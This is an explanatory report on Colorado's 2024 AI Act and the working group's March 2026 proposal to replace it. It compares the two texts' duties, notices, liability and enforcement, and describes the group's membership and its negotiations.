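# Stakeholder reactions to Colorado's March 2026 proposal to rewrite its AI Act

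## What was the Colorado AI Act, and why was it being rewritten?

The Colorado AI Act was a law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions that greatly affect people's lives, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or an apartment. The legislature passed it in May 2024 as Senate Bill 24-205, when no other state had a similar law. Its requirements never took effect. Lawmakers first postponed them and then, in May 2026, replaced the whole law with Senate Bill 26-189. Most of the replacement came from a working group that Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had convened in October 2025. The group published its draft on 17 March 2026.

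### What the 2024 law required

The law placed duties on developers, which build or substantially modify AI systems, and on deployers, which use them to make decisions about people. For example, a software company that sells a program for ranking résumés is a developer, and a hospital that uses the program to rank applicants for a nursing job is a deployer.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident gets something, or on its cost or terms. The decision must concern education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance, or legal services. A bank's refusal of a mortgage is a consequential decision. Algorithmic discrimination means unlawful unequal treatment or impact that results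 from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of their age, race, disability, sex or another protected trait. A likely case would be a résumé-screening program that marked down applicants over fifty because it had learned from the records of a young workforce. The law applied regardless of intent, as The Colorado Sun (2024) explained when Polis signed it.

Most of the duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. To be a substantial factor, an AI output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. A credit score that a loan officer used could count even if the officer would have refused the loan anyway.

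The act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to keep their systems from exposing people to risks of algorithmic discrimination that they knew about or should have foreseen. That standard is vague, and the law tied it to a checklist. A company that did everything on the list was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general rebutted that presumption in court.

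Developers mostly had to provide documentation. They had to give deployers summaries of the training data, the system's known limitations, a description of how they had tested it for discrimination, and instructions for its proper use. They also had to publish a statement on how they managed the risks. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

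The deployer had more duties. Our hospital would have had to run a risk management program, with written policies and named staff, and complete an impact assessment of the résumé program every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment would have had to describe the system's purpose, its input data and outputs, the foreseeable risks of discrimination, and what the hospital had done about them. If the hospital discovered actual discrimination, it too would have had 90 days to report it to the attorney general.

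The hospital also had to tell the applicant, before making the decision, that it was using a high-risk system. If it turned her down, it had to give her the principal reasons, including how much the system had contributed, what kind of data it had processed, and where that data came from. She could correct wrong data and appeal, with a human reviewing the decision if that was technically feasible.

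Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program and the impact assessment if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data. They still had to give people the notices and the appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. There was no private right of action, so the rejected nurse could not have sued under the law.

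### A law that its author agreed to revise

Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", he wrote in an attached letter, which warned of a "complex compliance regime", according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). His larger worry was that states would each regulate AI differently and leave companies with a patchwork of rules. That worry had become more pressing during the session. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader who wrote the law, had drafted it alongside a matching bill in Connecticut, but just before the final votes Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto his state's version. The Polis administration asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force, but he went ahead alone. Polis took comfort in the start date of 1 February 2026, which left more than a year and a half to fix the law.

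Efforts to revise the law began almost at once. In June 2024 Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser published an open letter promising to "engage in a process to revise the new law", a phrase Weiser later quoted to legislators in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025). The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025) reports that they wanted to narrow the definition of AI, focus on developers rather than on small businesses that use other companies' software, and tie the consumer's right of appeal to the attorney general's power to investigate. They also proposed replacing disclosure in advance with ordinary enforcement after the fact. This would have changed the law's basic design, which was to make companies look for discrimination before anyone complained of it. The law's own author was therefore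 on record as open to such a change from June 2024.

Agreeing on the changes was another matter. A legislative task force of 26 members, with Rodriguez in the chair, met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) found apparent consensus only on "a handful of relatively minor proposed changes". On the points that mattered most the members recorded firm disagreement and made no recommendation:

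- what should count as a "substantial factor", and so which systems the law would reach
- whether to keep the duty of care at all
- how large the small-business exemption should be
- whether companies should get a right to cure, meaning a chance to fix a violation before the attorney general acts
- how far trade secrets should excuse a company from disclosure
- what the consumer's right of appeal should look like

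Rodriguez tried again with Senate Bill 25-318, which he introduced on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), the bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care. KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025) reported that it would also have delayed the most laborious requirements until 2027 and widened the small-business exemption to companies with fewer than 100 workers. Despite these concessions, the technology industry still opposed it. "Both sides were not happy with the bill," said Rodriguez, who on 5 May asked the committee hearing it to shelve it. The committee voted 5 to 2 to do so.

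Weiser, the only official who could enforce the law, called it "problematic" in his testimony that day and asked for a year's delay. He said impact assessments should be the responsibility of developers, who design products for known uses, and that policing every deployer would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his office. The same day, Polis, Weiser, the mayor of Denver and three members of Congress wrote to legislators asking them to postpone the law to January 2027, but it was too late in the session to do so.

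### The special session of August 2025

Polis called the legislature back in August, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million, but he also put the AI law on the agenda. Legislators introduced four rival bills. Simon's commentary *Colorado’s AI Act*, which is strongly sympathetic to the law, cites a count of roughly 150 lobbyists hired to work on Rodriguez's bill alone.

By the night of Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats were telling colleagues that they had the framework of a deal, but it collapsed the next morning over liability. The bill would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for violations, meaning that either could be made to pay for the entire harm. In the hospital's case, the software company could have had to pay for discrimination against applicants it had never dealt with. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation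 of Colorado AI law* traces the clause to an amendment that Rodriguez introduced late on Sunday, while Simon reports that joint liability was in the bill from an early stage. According to both accounts, Rodriguez removed the safe harbor, which would have shielded companies in certain circumstances, and the industry would not accept that exposure.

Technology companies argued that no other state had such a rule and that AI development would leave Colorado. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability" (KUNC, *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law*, 2025). He then cut everything from the bill except a delay of the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Representative Brianna Titone, his co-sponsor on the 2024 law, took her name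 off the bill in protest. The House passed the delay by 48 votes to 14, and all but two of the "no" votes came from Democrats (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Polis signed it on 28 August.

Simon reads this as a defeat for the industry, which had spent heavily and won a five-month delay but no narrower scope or safe harbor. That was true of the text in August 2025, but it did not predict well what would happen next, because the fight had also shown that the law's supporters could not pass their own changes over the industry's objections. In October, Polis gave the problem to the new working group, which included no legislators.

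### Pressure from Washington

While Coloradans argued over the act, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led an attempt to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP lawmakers push for new national AI legislation*. In November Republicans considered attaching a similar ban to the annual defense bill, an idea that Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) called a long shot.

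President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Colorado's is the only state law the order names as an example of excess. Trump wrote that its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". The argument is that a company afraid of unequal outcomes might change a model's accurate answers to even them out. The 2024 law does not require this, and Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* noted that no Colorado law requires anyone to alter truthful outputs.

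An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force whose sole job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list stood to lose part of their federal broadband funding, and other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its law.

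By mid-March much of this was still a threat. The Commerce Department had missed its deadline, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), though the risk to broadband money had already helped persuade Virginia's lawmakers to hold back. In January, Lattof (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for Colorado's legislators by their own nonpartisan staff, that outside experts thought the order would probably end up in court. In Congress, Politico's *White House releases AI policy blueprint for Congress* reported, Senate Majority Leader John Thune had spoken earlier in March of folding a bill to override state AI laws into a package on children's online safety. Cruz hoped to have a text by the end of April. The White House released its blueprint on 20 March, three days after the working group's draft.

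Colorado's leaders objected to the method more than to the goal. Polis had at first supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws and still wanted a national framework, but he told Axios he was encouraged about the chances of a new state bill in 2026 (*Colorado bucks Trump's AI order*, 2025). Weiser wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* that a good federal system would override state authority in most areas, but he thought broad preemption was a mistake until one existed. Although he wanted Colorado's law changed, he promised to "turn to the courts" to defend the state's right to have it if Trump went ahead with the order.

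### Why the calendar favored a deal

Colorado's legislature meets for 120 days a year, and its 2026 session ran from 14 January to 13 May. The duties in the 2024 law would begin 48 days after the session closed. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado delays comprehensive AI law with further changes anticipated* (2025) had warned that even a successful rewrite would leave companies little time to prepare. If legislators didn't pass a rewrite by 13 May, only another special session could stop the original law from taking effect as written, including its requirement for impact assessments. That was the worst possible outcome for companies that had spent two years fighting the law.

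Waiting for the law to take effect on 30 June was risky for consumer and labor groups. The attorney general, its sole enforcer, had called it problematic, and the governor wanted it changed. Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, had already told The Gazette that she would support another delay if talks failed. Federal money was at stake. Term limits barred Rodriguez, the law's most powerful defender, from running again, according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, so this was his last regular session. The groups may well have preferred a weaker law that the attorney general was willing to enforce to a strong one that might never take effect.

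The working group met more often once the session opened and concentrated on liability, appeals and a few key definitions, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). These were largely the questions the task force had left open a year earlier. When the group released its draft on 17 March, legislators had eight weeks left to pass it.

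## What would the March 2026 proposal have changed?

The March proposal covered much the same decisions as the 2024 law but would have changed companies' duties. Companies would have had to tell people when technology influenced a decision about them, but would no longer have had to look for discrimination in their own systems. People they turned down could have found out more, corrected their data and asked for a human to review the decision. In Law Week Colorado's *New draft poised to replace Colorado AI Act*, Sophie Baum of the law firm Hogan Lovells called this "a fundamental shift" from European-style risk management toward disclosure. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026) likewise compares the draft to the rules on automated decisions in data privacy laws rather than to the EU's AI Act.

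The draft itself, the Colorado AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), runs to 13 pages and would have replaced the whole of the 2024 law. These were the main differences:

| | 2024 law | March proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems, which infer how to produce an output | Any computation on personal information that helps decide about a person |
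| Threshold | Output assists the decision and could alter it | Output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| Fields | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programs and impact assessments | Yes, except for some small deployers | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before the decision | Direct, with a description of the system | Brief, and a posted notice or link is enough |
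| Notice after a refusal | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, data types and sources | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; data details on request |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, for three years |
| Fixing a violation | A defense for companies that find and fix their own | 90 days after the attorney general's notice |
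| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Start | 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### Technology and decisions covered

The draft regulated automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and did not use the term "artificial intelligence system". ADMT meant anything that "processes personal information and uses computation" to produce a score, ranking, prediction or other output that helps someone decide about an individual. Argento and Gordon, of the employment law firm Littler, argue in *Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Law Could Be on the Chopping Block* that this would substantially expand the technology covered. For example, a program that gives a rental applicant 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 30 for an eviction fits the definition of ADMT, but it was arguably outside the 2024 law because it follows fixed rules and infers nothing.

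They are right about the definition, but other parts of the draft narrowed the law again. The draft excluded calculators, databases, antivirus programs and similar software, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. It also excluded tools that only summarize, organize, translate, draft or route information for a human reviewer. The 2024 law exempted a similar list of everyday software, but a program lost its exemption if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The draft had no such general exception.

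The draft would also have raised the threshold for coverage. It covered an ADMT only if its output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which meant the output had to be more than a minor factor and had to affect the outcome. The 2024 law could cover a low credit score even if the loan officer would have refused the loan anyway. The draft seems to exclude such a score because it required an actual effect. But it also listed scoring, ranking and recommending among the ways an output can affect an outcome, so one could argue that any score the officer actually used was enough. The draft would have let the attorney general settle such questions through rules, including presumptions and illustrative examples.

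The draft kept seven of the eight fields in the 2024 law, dropping legal services, and defined some of the seven more closely. Housing meant the lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado, insurance included pricing and claims, and government services included the renewal of benefits. Pricing decisions in any of the fields could count as consequential. For example, a decision by software to set a higher rent for one applicant was consequential if the difference was likely to limit, delay or effectively deny that person's access to the home.

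A long list of exclusions followed:

- routine or low-stakes matters, such as scheduling, classroom personalization and customer service triage
- advertising, product recommendations, search and content moderation
- cybersecurity and fraud prevention, including identity checks, though facial recognition qualified only if its sole purpose was to confirm that people are who they claim to be
- routine academic administration that does not materially influence a consequential decision

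The draft had separate exemptions for insurers and health care providers. Much like the 2024 law, it deemed an insurer compliant in its insurance business if a separate Colorado insurance statute already applied to it. The health care exemption was much wider than the 2024 law's, which covered only AI recommendations that were not high risk and that took effect only if a provider acted on them. Under the draft, providers subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, mostly had to give patients a general notice that they used such technology. They had to disclose more when software helped decide who qualified for financial assistance. Neither exemption covered employment, so a hospital that ranked nurses' résumés by computer would still have had to comply.

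The proposal would have removed the provision in the 2024 law that treated banks as compliant if their regulators examined them under equivalent AI rules. In return, lenders could have combined the new notice with the one federal credit law already requires. Schools could have used their existing procedures under the federal student privacy law.

The draft would have protected more people in one respect. The 2024 law covered only Colorado residents. The draft would also have covered anyone facing a decision about their access to an opportunity in Colorado, such as a woman in Kansas applying for an apartment in Denver.

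### Did the draft exclude ChatGPT?

Axios' *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026) reported that the draft excluded "large language models like ChatGPT", and Coltrain and Klamann wrote in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that such models "would not be affected". Both of these early press accounts omit the conditions on the exclusion.

The draft contains no exclusion for large language models as such. It mentions them by name only in its clauses on spreadsheets, where using one costs a spreadsheet its exemption. The exclusion that might fit ChatGPT covers technology that communicates in natural language to give people information, answer questions, make recommendations or generate content. It had two conditions:

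- The technology is "not contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended" for use in a consequential decision.
- It has an acceptable use policy that prohibits generating content for use in one.

A general chatbot could meet both conditions if its maker included the right prohibition in its terms, but a résumé-ranking product built on the same model could not, because its maker sells it for hiring.

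The difficult case is a landlord who pastes ten rental applications into an ordinary chatbot and asks which tenant to choose. Under the 2024 law, the chatbot lost its exemption once it became a substantial factor in the decision. The draft's exclusion depended on marketing, configuration, intent and terms of use, but the draft did not specify whose intent mattered. The law would cover this use if the landlord's intent counted, but if only the chatbot company's did, the landlord could violate the terms of use and still fall outside the law.

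The draft also protected companies whose general-purpose models were built into other people's products. A company was not a developer if someone else built its component into a covered ADMT without the company's actual knowledge. It also was not responsible as a developer once an unaffiliated company had modified its product for a different use.

### What developers owed deployers

The proposal would have required developers to give deployers a general statement of the technology's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as they knew them, and its known limitations and risks. Developers would also have had to supply instructions for use, monitoring and human review, and any information the deployer needed for its own notices. They would have had to tell deployers about material updates "within a reasonable time". They could have withheld trade secrets,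 but would have had to tell the deployer. These duties would have applied only if the developer had marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product for consequential decisions.

The Colorado General Assembly had required much more of developers in 2024, including an account of how they had tested for discrimination and checked their data sources for bias. Developers also had to disclose "reasonably foreseeable" risks, while the draft generally covered only known ones. Under the draft, a developer that never tested its product for bias would have had no known bias to disclose.

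### What deployers owed the people they judged

Under the proposal, before a decision, the deployer would have had to give "clear and conspicuous notice" that it used covered ADMT for consequential decisions and explain how to learn more. A prominent posting or a link near the point of the transaction would have been enough. The 2024 law required the deployer to notify the person directly if possible, and to describe the system, its purpose and the nature of the decision. It also required the deployer to mention any right the person had to opt out of profiling under Colorado's privacy law.

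Most of the information came later, and only for people who did badly. If a covered ADMT contributed to an adverse outcome, the deployer had 30 calendar days to provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's role in it
- a simple way to request the technology's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- information on how to obtain personal data and correct it
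- information on how to request human review, "if available"

Under the draft, adverse outcomes included refusals, the end of a service, and materially worse terms than similarly situated people got. The draft's 30-day deadline for the notice was an improvement for consumers, since the 2024 law set no deadline for its equivalent. But the draft required the deployer to describe only the decision and the technology's role, whereas the 2024 law required the principal reasons for the decision. A lender might try to comply with the draft by writing that it had declined an application partly because of an automated credit score, without explaining what was wrong with the application.

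The attorney general would have had to adopt rules on these disclosures by 31 December 2026, and how much a notice had to contain would have depended heavily on those rules. The draft called for public notice, written comments and at least one public meeting on the rules, and it allowed different guidance for each field. The new law would have taken effect on 1 January 2027, so companies could have received the final rules only hours before they had to follow them.

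**Correcting data.** A person could ask the deployer to correct factually wrong or materially inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, a tenant could challenge a record of an eviction that never happened, but not the score computed from it. Argento and Gordon list compliance with correction requests among the duties that the draft would remove. That overstates the change, since the draft expressly includes the right to correction. But it does so by referring to Colorado's privacy law, whose duties are limited to consumer data, and they reasonably ask whether those duties would now extend to data on employees and job applicants.

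**Human review.** The 2024 law let people appeal to a human if that was "technically feasible", which it nearly always is. The draft let them request a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company could refuse because of the cost. Companies and educational institutions had warned that the original wording would tie up most of their staff in appeals, according to The Sum & Substance. The draft did not define "commercially reasonable", but it did define the review, which the 2024 law had not. The reviewer needed training, the authority to overturn the decision, access to the relevant evidence and enough information to understand the system's output, and could not simply default to that output.

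Deployers would have had to keep compliance records for three years after each decision. Developers would have had to keep theirs, which could include version numbers and change logs, for three years after creating them. Under the 2024 law, the main document to keep was the impact assessment, which the draft would have abolished.

### Enforcement and the right to cure

As before, only the attorney general could enforce the law, and a violation counted as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. The draft created no new private right of action but preserved people's existing rights to sue under other laws.

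The proposal's main addition was a right to cure. The attorney general would have had to send a company written notice of an alleged violation and wait 90 days. A company that fixed the problem in that time and explained how would have paid no civil penalty, though the attorney general could still have asked a court for an order to prevent future violations. Companies that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly would not have been entitled to this grace period. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* reads the draft as allowing the attorney general to seek such orders without waiting, but the text places the notice and the 90 days before any legal action, which suggests otherwise. The right to cure had no expiry date, and legislators later shortened the 90-day period.

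The 2024 law also gave companies a defense in court for mistakes they fixed, but only if they had found the mistakes themselves, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. They also had to follow a recognized framework for managing AI risks. Under the draft, a company that had never checked its own compliance could wait for the attorney general's letter before fixing its mistakes, provided that it had not broken the law knowingly or repeatedly.

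### Dividing the blame for discrimination

The August 2025 deal had failed over liability, and the working group addressed the issue at length. In a discrimination suit under existing state law, the court would have divided liability between developer and deployer according to fault. The draft created no new joint and several liability, so it would not have made a developer newly liable for a deployer's share. A developer would have been liable only if the deployer had used the product for a purpose the developer had intended, marketed or contracted for, and the product had materially influenced the decision. A deployer would have remained responsible for its own acts, including uses the developer had not intended.

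The draft also voided contract clauses between developers and their customers that shifted the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other. Without this rule, a large software company might insist that its customers pay for any discrimination its product caused. The draft made an exception for a developer whose customer had misused the product, as long as the developer had met its documentation duties. Companies could still buy insurance to cover their own liability.

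The limit on developers' liability, read alone, could have blocked some claims that existing anti-discrimination law allows, but other clauses stated that the draft did not reduce existing remedies or displace liability that arises separately under state law. A court would have had to reconcile these provisions.

### What the draft deleted

The draft contained none of the following parts of the 2024 law:

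- the duty of reasonable care
- deployers' risk management programs
- impact assessments and annual reviews of each system for discrimination
- developers' and deployers' reports of discrimination to the attorney general
- public statements on how companies managed the risks
- the general duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious

The draft would also have removed the presumption that compliant companies had used reasonable care, along with the exemption for small deployers. *SB 189* (Rice, 2026), a Future of Privacy Forum comparison of the 2024 law with the bill that followed the draft, lists both among the protections businesses lost. But the exemption for small deployers covered only duties that the draft would have abolished for everyone, so a small landlord would have lost very little.

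Baum warned companies not to assume they could forget about discrimination, because they would still need to understand their systems well enough to describe them to the public. Disclosure does require some knowledge of the technology, but a company can accurately describe what data a program uses and what part it played in a decision without comparing its results for Black and white applicants.

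The draft had no prohibition on discrimination of its own, although Axios reported that it "would still prohibit discrimination" in education, employment, housing and the other listed fields. As Shook, Hardy & Bacon point out, it removed every reference to algorithmic discrimination and left the matter to existing anti-discrimination law. Discrimination that was already illegal would have remained so, and the draft confirmed that developers and deployers could be liable under that law and that using an ADMT was no excuse.

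Neither the March 2026 draft nor the 2024 law flatly banned algorithmic discrimination. The 2024 law defined it as *unlawful* treatment or impact, so, like the draft, it relied on other laws to determine what was forbidden. But the 2024 law also required companies to take care to prevent discrimination, and it let a public official act against a company that neglected this duty even if no victim had come forward. The draft would have removed both the duty and the official's power to enforce it.

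### A renter turned down by a score

Suppose a renter applies for an apartment in Denver owned by a company with several hundred employees. Screening software made by another firm examines her credit and rental history, scores her 48 out of 100 and recommends refusal. A leasing agent follows the recommendation. Both texts cover this case because the decision is about housing and the score determined it. Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026) uses a similar example.

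Under the 2024 law, much of the work would have taken place before she applied. The software maker would have had to tell the landlord how it had tested the product for discrimination, and the landlord would have had to check the software for discrimination every year. If either company found discrimination, it would have had to tell the attorney general.

The March proposal would have required the software maker to give the landlord its documentation and warn it of material updates, and the landlord to post its notice and respond properly to people it turned down. Both would have had to keep records, but neither would have had to examine whether the scores were fair.

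The renter's own experience would also have differed:

| | 2024 law | March proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The landlord tells her that it uses an AI system, and describes the system and its purpose. | She may see a link near the application form stating that the landlord uses ADMT. |
| After the refusal | She learns the main reasons, how far the score contributed, and what data the software used and where it came from. The law sets no deadline. | Within 30 days she learns what the landlord decided and what role the software played. |
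| If she asks for more | The landlord has already had to give her the data types and sources. | She can learn the software's name, version and maker, and the types and sources of data. |
| If the data are wrong | She can correct them and appeal to a human, if technically feasible. | She can ask for a correction, and for human review if commercially reasonable. |

If the landlord took the full thirty days to tell the applicant that software had scored her, another tenant would probably have moved in by then, and a successful review might not get her the apartment. The draft also set no deadline for answering her request for more information.

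Other laws would also have protected the renter. Colorado landlords must already give a written reason when they deny an application, according to Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 38-12-904*. If the landlord obtained a consumer report on her, an amendment by the Colorado General Assembly (2023) also entitles her to a copy and to notice of her right to dispute it. Federal law requires a notice too, even if the report was "only a minor factor", according to the FTC's *Tenant background check reports* (2023). The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, counts a screening company's risk score or recommendation as such a report. So the renter would still have learned why the landlord refused her, even though the draft did not require the landlord to explain. The draft would mainly have added information about the software and a chance of human review.

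Under the draft, she could complain to the attorney general if the landlord never sent the new notice, but she could not sue. The attorney general would write to the landlord, which could avoid a penalty by sending the notice within 90 days, unless it had ignored the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Suppose the software systematically gave Black applicants lower scores. The renter could bring a claim under existing anti-discrimination law, but she would first have to suspect the pattern, and the draft did not require either company to look for it. If she won, and the landlord had used the software as its developer intended, the court could divide the blame between them. If the landlord had screened tenants with a program sold for some other purpose, the developer could escape liability under the draft, leaving the landlord liable for the discrimination.

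## Who was in the working group, and how unanimous was its vote?

The working group voted unanimously for the March proposal, but nearly all of its members also asked for changes. They came from business, technology, consumer and civil rights groups that had disagreed about the 2024 law for almost two years, and they negotiated largely in private. None of them was a legislator, so they could not vote on whether the proposal became law.

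### Polis's instructions

Polis convened the group in a letter of 13 October 2025, which The Gazette quotes. He asked for "evidence-based policy solutions" that would reduce bias, avoid ambiguity, encourage innovation and economic growth, and fit national standards. He also asked members to look at other states' laws, including California's, and to consider enforcement and the duties placed on developers and deployers. "Colorado should not go it alone," he wrote. The instruction to fit national standards probably put the more unusual parts of the 2024 law, such as impact assessments, at a disadvantage before the group met.

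Polis also wanted different people from those who had failed the year before. The 2024 task force had included four lawmakers and some lobbyists. The new group had neither, and only five people served in both groups. "Without elected officials in the room," Polis said, he was turning to "those who know this issue best". Although lobbyists were banned, organizations that try to influence legislation were still represented. One of the five was Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which had fought over the law from the start.

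The Chamber also influenced the group's format. In August 2025 it had proposed a new working group overseen by a mediator, and The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* notes that Polis's group resembled that proposal. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports that Polis convened the group on the Chamber's recommendation. Furman told The Gazette that she had suggested a professional facilitator a year earlier. The job went to Berrick Abramson, president of Confluence Policy & Strategy Group. A mediator does not obviously favor business, but one side of the dispute had asked for this kind of negotiation.

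### The members

According to The Denver Post, the group had 18 members from three blocs: AI developers, companies and agencies that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups that had generally wanted tighter rules. The Gazette counted 19 members plus two without a vote. In May 2026, Woodruff (2026) still gave the number as 18 in *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*. The press coverage does not explain the difference.

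Accounts also differ on who took part. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists lawmakers, the governor's office and the attorney general's office among the participants, but Polis's statement contradicts the inclusion of lawmakers. Staff from the two offices may have held the non-voting seats, but the other accounts do not identify who did.

Press reports name six members. Coltrain and Klamann quote Furman, Adam Burrows, Marissa Molina and Anaya Robinson as members. The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) adds Roger Gose, and Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* (2026) adds Brittany Morris Saunders.

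| Member | Organization | Reported form of the yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Burrows | Range Ventures, a Denver investment firm | As written |
| Brittany Morris Saunders | Colorado Technology Association | With targeted revisions |
| Loren Furman | Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Not reported |
| Roger Gose | Garfield County school district, for the Colorado Association of School Executives | Not reported |
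| Marissa Molina | Community Economic Defense Project, a nonprofit that works with low-income people | Not reported |
| Anaya Robinson | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado | Not reported |

The governor's office also mentioned hospitals and large and small technology companies, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) mentions unions.

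The first hearing on the resulting bill, on 5 May 2026, offers a clue to who some of these were. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the witnesses in order. The first nine were Abramson, five of the six known members, and three other people: Hillary Jorgensen of the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, Kevin Vick of the Colorado Education Association (a teachers' union), and Joe Theine of the Colorado Hospital Association. The group's members seem to have testified first, so these three probably belonged to it, though the summary does not confirm this.

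### Five months of private talks

The group met behind closed doors, often with business and technology groups on one side and civil rights and labor groups on the other, The Sum & Substance reported in March. Burrows and Sam Gilman, a colleague of Molina's, carried messages between the business and consumer groups. Burrows told The Gazette that people were so divided that "we were pretty skeptical at the beginning". He said liability and enforcement alone took hundreds of hours. Members later said they had gone through 11 drafts, according to Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026).

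The 2024 Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force posted its presentations, meeting summaries and draft recommendations online, so anyone could see where its members disagreed. Press accounts call the new working group's meetings "not fully public", and outsiders had no comparable record of them. Colorado has had an open meetings law since 1972, on the principle that making public policy is "public business and may not be conducted in secret", as the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *Open Meetings Law* (2018) quotes it. The press accounts do not say whether the law applied to the working group.

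The talks ran months longer than planned. Members repeatedly postponed the final vote while they dealt with late disputes, including one over whether to exempt hospitals and insurers entirely. On Monday 16 March they were still negotiating into the night, and Furman suggested another delay. Polis announced the agreement the next day.

### What a yes vote meant

Polis thanked the members on 17 March for reaching "a unanimous agreement on AI policy". Coltrain and Klamann reported the same day that nearly every participant had also voted for "targeted revisions". The two statements are compatible, but Polis's quotation leaves out that the members had not settled on a text. The governor's office itself said that there were "refinements to be addressed during the legislative process", and Furman said that day that the framework "isn't a completely finished product" and that revisions were still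 coming in.

Neither the ballots nor a list of the requested revisions appears to be public, so it is hard to say exactly what the members committed to. Those who voted yes with targeted revisions may have accepted the draft as the basis for a bill while remaining free to ask for changes, or they may have made their support conditional on those changes. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the Colorado Technology Association voted to move the framework forward "based on" targeted revisions, which could mean that its support was conditional. Representative Titone also pointed to the "many caveats" attached to the yes votes.

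Without the list, nobody outside the group can tell whether the revisions concerned wording or substance, or whether they were compatible. If a union wanted to delete the right to cure and a trade association wanted to make it permanent, both could vote yes with targeted revisions. The vote would be unanimous even though no bill could satisfy both. Coltrain and Klamann immediately warned that one member's changes might "rankle" others.

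Burrows said he was one of the few who voted for the draft as it stood. The form of Gose's vote is unknown, but Gose hoped the draft would go ahead "without major changes".

Members' later actions give a better idea of how far the vote bound them. On 24 March, a week after the announcement, Molina's organization appeared as a member of a new coalition, the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology. In Towards Justice's *New Organization Will Protect Everyday Coloradans from Tech Overreach* (2026), Molina called for transparency when AI systems affect people's livelihoods and "accountability when they cause harm". That statement is consistent with supporting the draft, but also with planning to press for more. Saunders and Furman, who head the business associations, instead defended the process in *From pause to progress* (2026). They wrote that after the special session they had asked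 state leaders to bring more voices to the table, and "that is exactly what happened".

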